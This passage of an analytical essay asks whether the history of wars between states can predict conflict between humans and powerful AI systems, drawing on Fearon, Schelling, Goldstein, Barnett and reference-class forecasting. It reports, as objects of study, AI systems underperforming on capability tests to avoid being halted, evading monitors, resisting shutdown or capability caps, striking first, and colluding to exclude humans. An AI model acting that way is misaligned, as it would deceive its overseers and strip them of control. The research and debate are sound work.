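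Artificial agents might be better than states at making promises. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans can't. According to *Freeing Thucydides*, AIs could, for example, inspect each other's weights (the numbers that determine how a system behaves) or jointly train a successor to carry out an agreement. The paper acknowledges that weights don't directly reveal how a system will behave and that one party could sabotage the successor. But it argues that imperfect verification can be enough for a deal.

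These methods are most promising between AIs. Dai had already asked how humans would know that a mechanism designed by AIs wasn't a trick. A human who can't understand the inspection has to trust whoever carries it out. One risk is that AIs could make reliable agreements with one another that leave humans out.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) later proposed a more familiar kind of assurance, which is to give AI agents legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive anyone. This would help because an AI system that its owner can delete at will has little reason to reveal that its goals differ from its owner's. But courts can enforce a contract only if they are stronger than the parties to it, so the original commitment problem returns if AIs eventually become stronger than the state.

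### Peace on what terms

Even if the AIs agreed to a peace, Dai expected humans to lose their share before long, all at once or gradually through scams, persuasion, blackmail and theft. Humans would consume much more than they produced, so nobody else would have a strong reason to protect them. He compared them to landlords after communist takeovers. That is only one example, and pensioners usually keep their homes even though they also consume more than they produce. But pensioners can vote, and many have children who care about them.

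*AGI and war* reports that the economist Garett Jones has made an argument much like Barnett's, that the powerful today mostly prefer trading with the weak to destroying them, so a superintelligence might too. The post replies that most of the value in today's economy comes from human work, so killing people destroys what a conqueror would want. In Fearon's terms, the loss of workers is a large part of the cost of war. An AI system that could do all the work itself would not suffer that loss, and would have less to gain from trade.

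Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which humans lose much of their relative wealth, status and decision-making power without major violence, while AIs continue to coexist and cooperate with them. The bargaining model allows for this outcome and for worse ones. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the bargaining range moves from 60–80 to 80–100, and B may have to accept almost nothing.

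### What to count when counting peace

Barnett correctly observed that most people are not in a war zone, and he reasonably argued from this that human irrationality doesn't lead to constant war. But the observation is a problematic base rate for conflict between humans and AIs, because the rate depends on what one counts.

Suppose a hypothetical world has ten states with equal populations, two of which are rivals. Over a century, the rivals have five crises. Three lead to two-year wars, during which a quarter of each rival's people fight or live in the war zone. The other eight states never fight anyone. Ten states make 45 pairs, which over 100 years gives 4,500 "pair-years".

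| What one counts | How much of it involves war | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People, averaged over the century | 5 percent of people in 6 of 100 years | 0.3 percent |
| Pairs of states, year by year | 6 of 4,500 pair-years | 0.13 percent |
| Pairs of states over the whole century | 1 of 45 pairs | 2.2 percent |
| Calendar years | 6 of 100 years | 6 percent |
| Crises between the rivals | 3 of 5 crises | 60 percent |

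All five figures describe the same history. The first is the chance that a person picked at random is caught up in a war at a random moment, while the last is the chance that the next crisis ends in war. Barnett's count is of the first kind, but the question about AI is closer to the last, because it concerns two parties who want control of the same resources.

Counting pairs of states doesn't solve the problem, because most pairs have little to fight about. In Fearon's model, the cost of war is relative to what the winner could gain, so two states with little to win from each other count as having high costs even if a war would do them little damage. Their peace is very weak evidence of how rivals behave. Suppose the imaginary world also contained ten remote island states that nobody wanted to conquer. The number of pairs would rise to 190 and the yearly rate of war per pair would fall from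 0.13 to 0.03 percent, though the rivals would behave as before.

Counting only crises gives a figure that is too high, for the opposite reason. A crisis usually begins when ordinary bargaining is already going badly, so the count leaves out disputes that the rivals settled quietly. If 3 out of 5 crises led to war, the rate would be 60 percent, but if the rivals had also settled fifteen serious disputes without a crisis, it would fall to 3 out of 20, or 15 percent. In *Will AI and humanity go to war*, a paper partly inspired by the exchange between Barnett and Dai, Goldstein counts in roughly this way when noting that most conflicts do not end in war. The total number of serious disputes is the most useful denominator for the question but also the hardest to measure, because quiet settlements leave fewer traces than wars and historians have less reason to look for them.

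The length of time matters as well. Barnett's count describes a single moment, while humans and AIs might have to live together for centuries. If the chance of war in each period is $q$ and stays the same, the chance of at least one war in $n$ periods is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

The earlier example of North and South Korea started from a 20 percent chance of war per decade. At that rate, the chance of at least one war over five decades is about 67 percent, even though peace is more likely than war in each decade. States have often survived a war and returned to bargaining. Humans who lost a war to an AI system might not be able to bargain again, so for them the risk over the whole period matters more than the risk in a typical decade.

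Barnett also doubts that a war would have all the humans on one side and all the AIs on the other. If he is right, there would be many disputes between groups that include both, and a count of conflicts between human states or alliances might be a better guide than the record of any single pair. Even if most of those disputes ended in a settlement, there could still be a substantial chance that at least one would not.

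## The view that history teaches causes of war, not frequencies

A count of house fires is almost no help in estimating the risk of fire on a space station. It helps more to know that a fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, because an engineer can check the station for all three. Some scholars use past wars in this way. They ask what made bargaining fail when it failed, and whether the same conditions would hold between humans and artificial agents. Their argument replaces the frequency premise with a conditional one:

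1. When condition C holds between two parties, war becomes more likely.
2. C would hold between humans and powerful artificial agents.
3. So war between them would be more likely than it would be without C.

On this view, artificial agents don't have to resemble states in general for the history of war to apply to them. They only need the features that the causal explanation depends on, such as the ability to anticipate an opponent's moves. The conclusion is weaker, however, because we can predict only whether conflict becomes more or less likely, not how likely it is.

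The fullest argument of this kind is *Will AI and humanity go to war*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, published in *AI & Society* in July 2025. Goldstein starts from the bargaining model, in which fighting harms both sides and so gives them a reason to settle. He considers AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, which can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He looks for features of these systems that would prevent a settlement even if both sides acted rationally. He defines war as any large, sustained and violent conflict that the parties fight for a purpose, whether humans face one system, a swarm of copies or an AI government.

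### Misjudging the other side's strength

Two sides can't settle if their estimates of who would win are too far apart. Goldstein's examples are the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, when Cuban exiles backed by the United States invaded Cuba and lost within days, and, more tentatively, the American invasion of Iraq. The Bay of Pigs fits well, but Iraq fits less well because the United States correctly expected to beat the Iraqi army and misjudged what would come afterwards.

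These cases show that governments can be badly overconfident, but Goldstein also needs to show that the problem would be worse with AI. A state preparing for war can study its rival's budget, weapons and past campaigns, often over the same territory. To assess an AI system, it might have benchmark scores, but nobody knows how to use them to estimate the chance of winning a war. The two sides might fight over information and computer networks, with few precedents to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on an AI system. Its plans also emerge from training rather than written instructions, so its designers may not know what it would do in a situation they never tested.

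All this makes the outcome hard to predict, but uncertainty alone doesn't cause a war. Two equally unsure sides may both put the odds of either side winning at fifty-fifty and make a deal. Goldstein recognizes this and gives reasons why their estimates would diverge. AIs and humans may analyze the same evidence differently, and both may bluff, which works better when so little is known. He also expects many people to think of AI systems as docile tools and to treat human victory as certain. The two sides' demands could then add up to more than there is to divide, as in Wei Dai's example.

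As remedies, Goldstein proposes better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, research into how AI systems reach decisions, war games that involve AI, and systems that weigh evidence much as humans do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) uses a formal model to analyze a weakness in the tests. Suppose highly capable systems are fairly rare and humans would halt any system they knew was highly capable. Such a system then has a reason to do badly on the test, as long as it expects to gain more from continuing to operate than it loses by hiding its ability. This holds even for a system that shares human goals, if it values continuing to operate. The tests would therefore be least informative when humans most needed them. Mohseni recommends that humans not base the decision to halt a system on its capability alone.

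### A rival that is getting stronger

Two sides that agree about today's odds may still fight if they expect the odds to change. Suppose humans and AIs are dividing a pot of 100, a war would destroy 20 of it, and each side has an even chance of winning today. A war now is worth half of 80, or 40, to each side. In a few years, however, the AIs will have a three-in-four chance of winning. A war will then be worth only a quarter of 80, or 20, to the humans, so AIs that concede no more than they must will offer them 20. The humans can get 40 by fighting today and at most 20 by waiting, so they fight.

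The AIs could promise an even split, which would give each side 50, but the humans have no reason to believe them, because the AIs could get 80 by threatening a war once they were stronger. Political scientists call this form of the commitment problem a power shift.

Goldstein cites Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growth. He also cites scholars who think Germany fought in 1914 to stop Russia from gaining on it. His third example is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The Israeli raid is the clearest example of attacking to keep a rival from growing stronger, but it was a single air strike and no war between the two countries followed. Historians still argue about Germany's reasons. Other rising powers grew without provoking an attack, as the United States did when its industry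 overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century. Goldstein mentions a theory that could explain such cases, in which it matters whether the rising state is content with existing arrangements, for instance because it profits from trade.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a power shift in favor of AI. Systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly once a system is large enough. And AI systems can help build better AI systems, which could keep accelerating progress. He worries most about sudden jumps, because Fearon argued in a 1996 paper that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift.

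Suppose the humans' prospects in the example fall from 40 to 20 over ten years, by 2 a year. The humans lose only 2 by waiting another year, and the AIs can hand over that much in goods that the humans use up at once. The humans never have a reason to attack, though they end up as weak as they would after a sudden jump. With a sudden jump, the AIs would have to hand over more than 20 in advance, in a form they could not take back. So slower progress makes a preventive war less likely, but it doesn't protect the humans' share.

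The AIs might also strike first because they expect humans to attack while they still can. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have neglected a similar danger, that an AI system could come to see humans as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them. The published version of Goldstein's paper, quoted in The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?*, adds that fighting becomes rational for AIs once they control so many resources that their chance of success outweighs the advantage humans get from building in a way to shut them down.

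Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. His own analysis suggests why AIs might resist. Some bargains shift power because the thing being bargained over is itself a source of power. In 1967, Israel and Syria (Goldstein mistakenly says Lebanon) disputed the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would dominate the other. Similarly, even a limited right to self-improve would give AIs some extra power, and an off-switch would give humans more. The two sides would therefore have reason to fight over a cap on capabilities, and humans would have to impose it while the AIs were still too weak to refuse.

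A binding promise would solve the problem without a cap on the AI's growth. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitment devices that penalize a broken promise from those that remove the option of breaking it. An AI system that kept growing might become too powerful for any fixed penalty to deter, so removing the option looks safer, if it is possible. Mohseni points out that the device would have to bind an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it, and concludes that humans should build the device while they can still halt the AI's development.

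Even a sincere promise may not reassure others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how rivals would react if the United States gained a decisive lead through AI, and notes that they might doubt that its good intentions would last once it had overwhelming power. Humans could have the same doubt about a sincere AI system.

Another approach is to make the rising side content with peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems legal rights, including rights to make contracts and own property, so that they can gain from trading with humans. Mohseni replies that such rights keep the peace only while trade is worth more to the AIs than breaking the rules, and that the gains from trade shrink as AIs need humans less. Salib and Goldstein accept part of this, since they leave the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans, out of their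 argument.

### How enemies limit a war

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war spreads once it has started. He illustrates it with a game in which each side chooses total or limited war. The table shows what one side receives.

| | The other side fights a total war | The other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| This side fights a total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| This side fights a limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

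Let $q$ be the chance that the other side will hold back. Holding back then yields $0.4q$ on average, and total war yields $0.3q + 0.1(1-q)$. Holding back is better when

$$0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each side will limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Both would prefer a limited war, but they may be unable to discuss the limits.

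In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explains how people solve such problems without talking. They look for a focal point, an option so conspicuous that each expects the other to choose it. People who must divide 100 dollars without communicating can settle on half each. Enemies can likewise settle on limits marked by rivers, borders or types of weapon. In the Korean War, as Schelling describes in *Arms and Influence* (1966), both sides fought as hard as they could within such limits. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China or use nuclear weapons, and its opponents did not bomb the port of Pusan or American bases in Japan.

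Poison gas is Schelling's best-known example. Germany, Britain and the United States all had it in the Second World War, but none used it against the others on the battlefield. Moral revulsion can't explain Germany's restraint, since the Nazis murdered people with gas in their death camps. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed chemical weapons in war, but the ban could be enforced only by threatening to use gas in return. Schelling thinks the rule held partly because "no gas" was so simple. A rule allowing gas only against soldiers, or only in defense, might have made more sense, but it would have raised questions about what counted as a violation, and one misunderstanding could have ended all restraint.

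Germany also had reasons not to use gas that had nothing to do with a tacit agreement. Legro (2000) writes that many of Germany's newest chemical agents were not ready for use when the war began, that raw materials ran short and that early victories made gas seem less necessary. He adds that fear of Allied retaliation influenced at least the German armed forces.

Japan is a better test, because it used gas against China but not against the Western powers. According to *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), the army's chief of staff banned gas when Japanese troops entered southern Indochina in July 1941, presumably because Western armies could reply in kind. Italy also used gas against the Ethiopians in 1936 (EuropeNow, *Holding Their Breath*, 2024) but not against the Allies. Whether each country used gas seems to have depended on whether the victim could retaliate.

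Fear of retaliation also explains only part of why states have held back from using chemical weapons. The American Legion (2013) points to scores of wars in which one side had chemical weapons and did not use them, even though the other could not reply in kind. Schelling's theory is best at explaining where the line lay, while fear of retaliation explains much of why Japan, Germany and Italy did not cross it against the Allies.

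### An opponent without cities or civilians

If that is right, humans might have little to threaten AIs with in return. Goldstein points out that an AI system can't choke on gas, and that almost any general-purpose system might be able to join the fighting, so there may be no AI civilians for humans to spare in exchange for AIs sparing human civilians. AIs may also have no farms or towns, and their data centers might be in human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing other humans.

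He suggests several ways to create the missing similarities. Humans could give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, keep military systems clearly separate from civilian ones, or build systems with physical bodies. They could also publish a list of equivalents, which might pair each human city with a particular cluster of computers that humans would destroy if AIs attacked the city. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed a similar list for human adversaries in 1955.

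This exchange would be very unequal, because an AI system could keep copies of itself elsewhere and the people in the city could not. Destroying every copy of a system would be closer to killing someone. A ban on doing so would also be all or nothing, as Schelling's limits need to be, but nobody could easily tell whether a copy had survived. Electricity may be a better basis for a limit, because cities and data centers both depend on it, power stations are easy to identify, and "no attacks on power stations" is nearly as simple as "no gas". That limit would stop working if the AIs had their own secure supply.

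Goldstein is probably too pessimistic in fearing that engineers will create AI systems without the human culture on which focal points depend. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they have plenty of information about what humans find conspicuous. Some focal points also don't need a common culture. Schelling mentions two scientists who suggested listening for signals from other planets at 1,420 megacycles, a frequency that hydrogen emits and any astronomer anywhere should know.

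A reply can also be understood without being in kind. In late 1964, when Syrian artillery fired on Israeli civilians, Israel sent aircraft against the guns. In Schelling's account, Israel had previously answered shelling of its military outposts with ground fire, and it used aircraft partly to answer one break with routine by another. Humans might similarly answer an AI system's attack on a city by cutting off computing power. Announcing the rule beforehand would help, even if no AI system agreed to it. Schelling imagines two parachutists. Before their plane fails, one casually says that he would head for the highest hill if they ever had to find each other. The other may think the plan is stupid, but both will go to the hill. An AI system could likewise recognize a limit that humans had proposed, though whether it kept to the limit would depend on what it stood to lose.

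### Many parties, or none that can negotiate

A reader of the online introduction to Goldstein's paper objected that neither humans nor AIs would be a single party. Goldstein answered that AIs only need to act together well enough to compete with states, and the paper describes how they might come to do so. AI workers could begin with strikes, then pool money for projects that benefit all of them, set up a police force to protect themselves and eventually collect taxes. Even without a government of their own, they could fight a guerrilla war inside a human state, and most wars today are civil wars.

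Disunited AIs could fight, and they would also find it harder to keep a peace. Mohseni's model includes AI variants that spread faster the more resources they keep. Suppose most of them leave a tenth of their resources to humans and a few leave nothing. Those that leave nothing take over unless their expected penalty is at least a tenth of their resources. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate 15 percent of what they have, the expected penalty is 7.5 percent, so they spread.

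Divisions among humans would cause problems too. If several identical human groups could each supply what the AIs needed, the groups would undercut one another until none gained anything from a deal. Human leaders might also start a war for their own purposes. Goldstein mentions the argument that Argentina's rulers fought over the Falklands in 1982 to distract from trouble at home, and thinks leaders could scapegoat AI systems that had displaced workers.

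One of his proposals is to build AI systems with very different designs, so that they have trouble organizing. This makes sense only if disunity among AI systems helps humans. Disunity might weaken the systems in a war, but then no one could promise humans peace on behalf of all of the systems.

Another reader thought the framework might not apply, because nobody can negotiate with a hurricane or an asteroid. Bargaining through threats and offers doesn't require talks, as the example of gas shows, but it does require an opponent that adjusts its behavior to what it expects humans to do. A system that carried out a fixed plan without considering human reactions would be more like the asteroid. Goldstein's argument doesn't cover such a system, since he discusses only AIs that reason strategically.

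### Theories that came from the same wars

A deeper objection is that scholars developed these theories largely by studying wars between states. If those wars are poor evidence about artificial agents, the theories may be too.

The theories also fit past wars rather easily. The 1904 war between Russia and Japan looked earlier like a clear case of disagreement about the odds, but the political scientist Jack Levy, whom Goldstein quotes, lists it as an example of a power shift, because Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway. Both causes may have contributed, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that information and commitment problems are often intertwined. But a war that can serve as an example of either cause is weak evidence for both.

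The theories have not always carried over to a new opponent, even when both sides were human governments with cities and civilians. Schelling treated the moves in a limited war as bargaining, which succeeds when one side concedes enough, as Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* explains. The American bombing of North Vietnam, which began in 1965, followed much of this logic. It was meant to signal that worse would follow unless North Vietnam gave way, but North Vietnam kept fighting.

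The best reply is that much of the support for these mechanisms comes from outside war. The power-shift example requires only two parties that pursue their own interests, a future change in strength and nobody to enforce a promise. In Schelling's experiments on focal points, people who could not communicate often managed to make matching choices. There is also evidence from organisms that have no beliefs or governments. Mohseni describes partnerships between species that broke down when one partner stopped needing the other. For example, the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, a structure descended from a once independent partner, after acquiring another way to do the work it had needed the mitochondrion for.

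This is a good reason to think the mechanisms could affect artificial agents, but it doesn't show how often they would be strong enough to cause a war. Schelling admitted that his own theory "gives us no new strong sense of probability". He thought the limits on the fighting in Korea and the absence of gas in the Second World War were more persuasive evidence that enemies can limit a war than anything in his analysis.

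Some of Goldstein's remedies also depend on frequencies. He suggests giving AIs a place in democratic institutions, or a democratic state of their own, because democracies have almost never fought one another. Scholars disagree about why, and until they know, nobody can check whether the same cause would keep the peace with AIs.

The same difficulty affects his main conclusion, that war between AIs and humans is relatively likely. Suppose his three causes would triple the odds of war compared with a serious dispute between human states. If such disputes lead to war 10 percent of the time, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the chance of war becomes 25 percent. If they lead to war 1 percent of the time, the chance rises only to about 3 percent. Features that make peace easier, such as an ability to make commitments that humans can't, would lower both figures. Studying the causes of war might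 justify the factor of three, but it doesn't provide the starting figure.

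## The view that no past class of agents fits

If certain conditions triple the odds of war, a forecaster still needs to know the starting odds. People who hold the fourth view doubt that history can provide them. They reject the membership premise, which puts powerful artificial agents in the same class as past powerful agents. Some distrust all analogies, while others object more narrowly to the probabilities that people try to extract from the past.

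### Analogies and the pictures they leave behind

Matthew Barnett, who argued that AIs would usually bargain, also objected in 2024 to most of the analogies people use for AI. His ten examples include the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of advanced AI to a superior alien species that humans invite to be their slaves, and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of it to nuclear weapons. Barnett accepts that such comparisons can explain an idea, but he complains that people treat them as arguments and that the audience comes away with a detailed picture of how AI will behave that nobody has defended.

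Barnett's best example is a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who likened training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee over a golden retriever. The comparison is enough to show that a well-treated system could turn on the people who raised it. To show that this is likely, Cotra would need a reason to think AI resembles a chimpanzee more than a dog. Barnett sees no such reason, only that the chimpanzee makes a more alarming picture.

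He accepts an analogy as evidence only when it is treated as a single case in a reference class. The person making the comparison must then search for every relevant case, including those that count against the comparison, and count how they turned out. For Cotra's example, this means listing the animals that people have raised and recording how often they attacked their owners. By this standard, Miller's catalogue of precedents illustrates a danger but doesn't show how likely it is, and a catalogue of states that left their neighbors alone would have the same limitation.

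Some evidence suggests that comparisons sway people even when they add no information. Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, describes a 2011 study in which participants read about crime in a city. Those who read that crime was a "beast" leaned toward tougher law enforcement, while those who read that it was a "virus" gave more weight to policies resembling public health. Most people in both groups still preferred law enforcement.

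### The case for analogies

In one of several replies, a reader pointed out that Barnett's alternative also relies on comparison. Barnett expected people to train AI systems on human data, inspect and select them, and employ them in roles much like human jobs. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The reader answered that these systems don't exist yet, so Barnett was comparing them to today's chatbots without saying so, whereas someone who compares them to chimpanzees at least makes the argument explicit.

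The reader is right that extrapolation assumes a resemblance, but Barnett has a better reason than Cotra to assume one. Developers build each generation of AI systems with methods and data carried over from the last, while AI systems have no such connection to chimpanzees. The same reason counts against using great powers as a model. States contributed to the text that AI systems learn from, but states and language models are produced by very different processes.

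Another reader thought people should judge an analogy by the point it makes, not by which things it compares. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody objects that fields lack other properties of strings. This defense works for some of the historical cases. Kokotajlo used Cortés against the claim that an agent needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Cortés's small force gained control of an empire, which is a counterexample to the general rule behind that claim whether or not an AI system resembles him. The defense is much weaker when the cases are used to estimate how often such an agent would try to take over.

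The Institute for Law & AI seems too generous in suggesting that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. In lawsuits over AI image generators, artists' lawyers called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Critics replied that the systems store no such copies. One side of that dispute is mistaken about a fact. Comparing AI to a great power also involves factual claims, for example that the system would value its own survival, and people can examine those claims one at a time.

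Another of Barnett's readers worried most about the comparisons that seem most natural. People know they know nothing about aliens, so comparing AI to aliens is unlikely to produce a confident, detailed forecast. Comparing future AI to today's language models could, because they obviously resemble each other. Barnett answered that "alien" usually brings to mind a Hollywood creature bent on extermination. Both have a point, and the comparison to great powers may combine the two problems, since historians can supply a great deal of detail about states and most of it is about war.

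### Whether Barnett follows his own rule

Barnett's argument about war uses models that economists and political scientists developed for human states, so he may be doing what he tells others not to do.

The central part of his argument doesn't rely on an analogy with states. It uses a bargaining model with explicit assumptions, and if those assumptions hold between humans and an AI system, the model's conclusion follows whether or not the system resembles a state. He wants people to use this kind of explicit model in place of analogies.

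Other parts of his argument do depend on resemblance. He defends the models as well tested, but the tests concerned humans. Those tests are evidence about AI only if AI systems share whatever made the models' predictions come true. He also uses a base rate, that most people are not in a war zone, without first searching for all the relevant cases.

Barnett's questions about genetically engineered humans and computer emulations of people are also vivid comparisons. A critic could ask why he didn't choose livestock, which humans have never negotiated with. Barnett could reply that cattle can't talk, and that his argument covers only parties who can communicate. He also uses the engineered humans only to ask why people expect compromise with them but war with AI. That use is legitimate under the rule his readers proposed, but it isn't evidence about how often AIs would compromise.

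### One case in several classes

Barnett recommends searching for every relevant case, but we still have to decide which cases are relevant. This is the reference class problem, which was fairly mild for the Edinburgh trams.

An insurer has records of 1,000 young drivers, of whom 100 had an accident last year, and of 1,000 van drivers, of whom 20 did. A new customer is young and drives a van. Her risk is 10 percent if the insurer treats her as a young driver and 2 percent if it treats her as a van driver. The insurer can't look only at young van drivers, because it knows that ten people are in both groups but not which ten. The totals would be the same whether none of those ten had an accident or all of them did, so the rate among young van drivers could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

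Records of young drivers and of van drivers don't determine the accident rate of young van drivers if no young person has ever driven a van. Artificial agents with the power of a state would pose the same problem. Such an agent might face weaker rivals, as Cortés's cannon crews did in a single battle. It would also be a product that a company had designed and tested, a newcomer with abilities that the existing inhabitants lacked, and possibly a trader with a lot to sell. Each of those classes has its own record, but no past case belongs to all of them, and the separate records don't determine how an agent that did would behave.

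Philosophers used to treat this mainly as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it also affects versions of the other main accounts, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of confidence. His partial solution was to treat every probability as conditional from the start. The customer's risk is 10 percent given that she is young and 2 percent given that she drives a van, and the two figures don't conflict. Hájek conceded that this doesn't solve the practical problem, because the insurer still has to decide which figure to use when it sets her premium.

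Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that the problem is less serious when estimating many individuals' probabilities at once than when estimating just one. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its forecasts were right on average among the young, among van drivers and among any other large group it cares about, and then correct them. Nobody can do this for the first few powerful artificial agents, because there would be too few cases to average over.

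### Extinction from AI as an event like no other

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They write that a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by appealing to past frequencies, a trusted model or personal judgment, but they think all three fail here.

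Past frequencies are useful to the extent that the process behind the new event resembles the one behind the old events. The resemblance is nearly perfect for a coin toss. For car accidents, the choice of data might change an estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to match to past cases. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggested treating it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI far harder still. People have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but in their view none of these provides any evidence about whether humans will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

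A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can use thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often a very large one should occur and how much energy it would release. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because an asteroid is a purely physical system. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

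If no past class of agents fits, forecasters have to rely on judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert said 3 percent, but a quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent, and the lowest quarter gave figures close to zero. The forecasters might well give different figures now.

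A forecaster could exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from the scores, so even the best record does not show that someone's estimates of such risks can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the exact probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would score better.

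This is a strong argument against trusting any particular number, but a less convincing argument that past cases contain no information. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and if resemblance weakens gradually, the evidence should weaken with it. A poor reference class would then still support a vague estimate.

They also limit their claim to public policy. They don't object to forecasting as research, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification, and that a guess isn't enough. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess, even if it never states a probability, because inaction makes sense only if the risk is small enough to ignore.

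Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to both sides of the debate about great powers. If states are too different from artificial agents, then neither side can cite the wars that states fought as grounds for alarm or the wars they avoided as grounds for reassurance. Studying causes may still be useful, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past catastrophes can offer qualitative insight.

### Where the outside view has worked

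Defenders of the outside view have a good answer to anyone who says a case is unique. People nearly always think so, as Kahneman's textbook team did. According to Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman still relied on the team's story decades later and told an interviewer that he knew no better way to explain what a reference class is.

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) supports the method by citing Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that, given equal skill, the outside view was "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" than reasoning from the details of the case. It also cites Tetlock's finding that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff adds that the method tends to feel wrong even where it works, so the feeling that it's wrong for AI is weak evidence against it.

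That seems right about the feeling, but there are other reasons for doubt. Kahneman and Lovallo were writing about decisions in organizations, where planners can often look up how dozens of similar projects went. Tetlock's tournaments mostly asked about political and economic events that would be settled within about a year, so the organizers could score the answers. In both settings, forecasters who chose a bad reference class would eventually find out. The results are good evidence that base rates correct overconfidence about fairly ordinary events, but they don't establish whether a base rate from a remote class beats careful reasoning about something new.

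Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects to how people use the outside view in arguments. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he describes a family of moves that imply a debate should stop and that anyone who continues is being unreasonable. Stopping would be appropriate if, for example, a series of replicated experiments had tested the exact question and found a large effect, but people often appeal to the outside view without any comparable evidence.

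One person might class warnings about AI with failed prophecies of the end of the world and estimate a risk near zero. Another might class AI with the first humans to reach the Americas, where most of the large animals then died out, and estimate a very high risk. Each can accuse the other of ignoring the outside view. Neither can settle the matter by discussing how AI works, because the method requires setting such details aside. People call this "reference class tennis". One of Barnett's readers thought that people who do this are just trading analogies, and suggested that a reference class is good to the extent that it's uncontroversial. "Powerful agents" fails that test, which a class like tram extensions passes easily.

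Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should be only a starting point for discussion. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate.

### Six classes and a very wide range

In his own document, he tried to do this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds humans across most kinds of thinking. He assembled six classes and used them to estimate the chance of human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control. The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years after AGI arrives.

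| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived species with superior abilities | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | |
| Governments and corporations | | 20% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% (chance of transforming the world) |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0.07% | 30.5% (share of the economy) |
| Defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | |

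Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to species, then to the known extinction threats, and far less to the others. He also reduced the weight of estimates that largely repeated one another. He had little confidence in the extinction estimate based on existing AI systems, because such systems had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents and no statistical distribution fitted the data.

The species class illustrates the reference class problem. About half of the world's very large animal species (megafauna) went extinct shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the class, the rate is 50 percent. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is about 6 percent. For the roughly 450 species of primate, the average is 0.1 percent. The rate falls by a factor of 450 because of which relatives of humans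 are included, even though the extinctions counted are the same.

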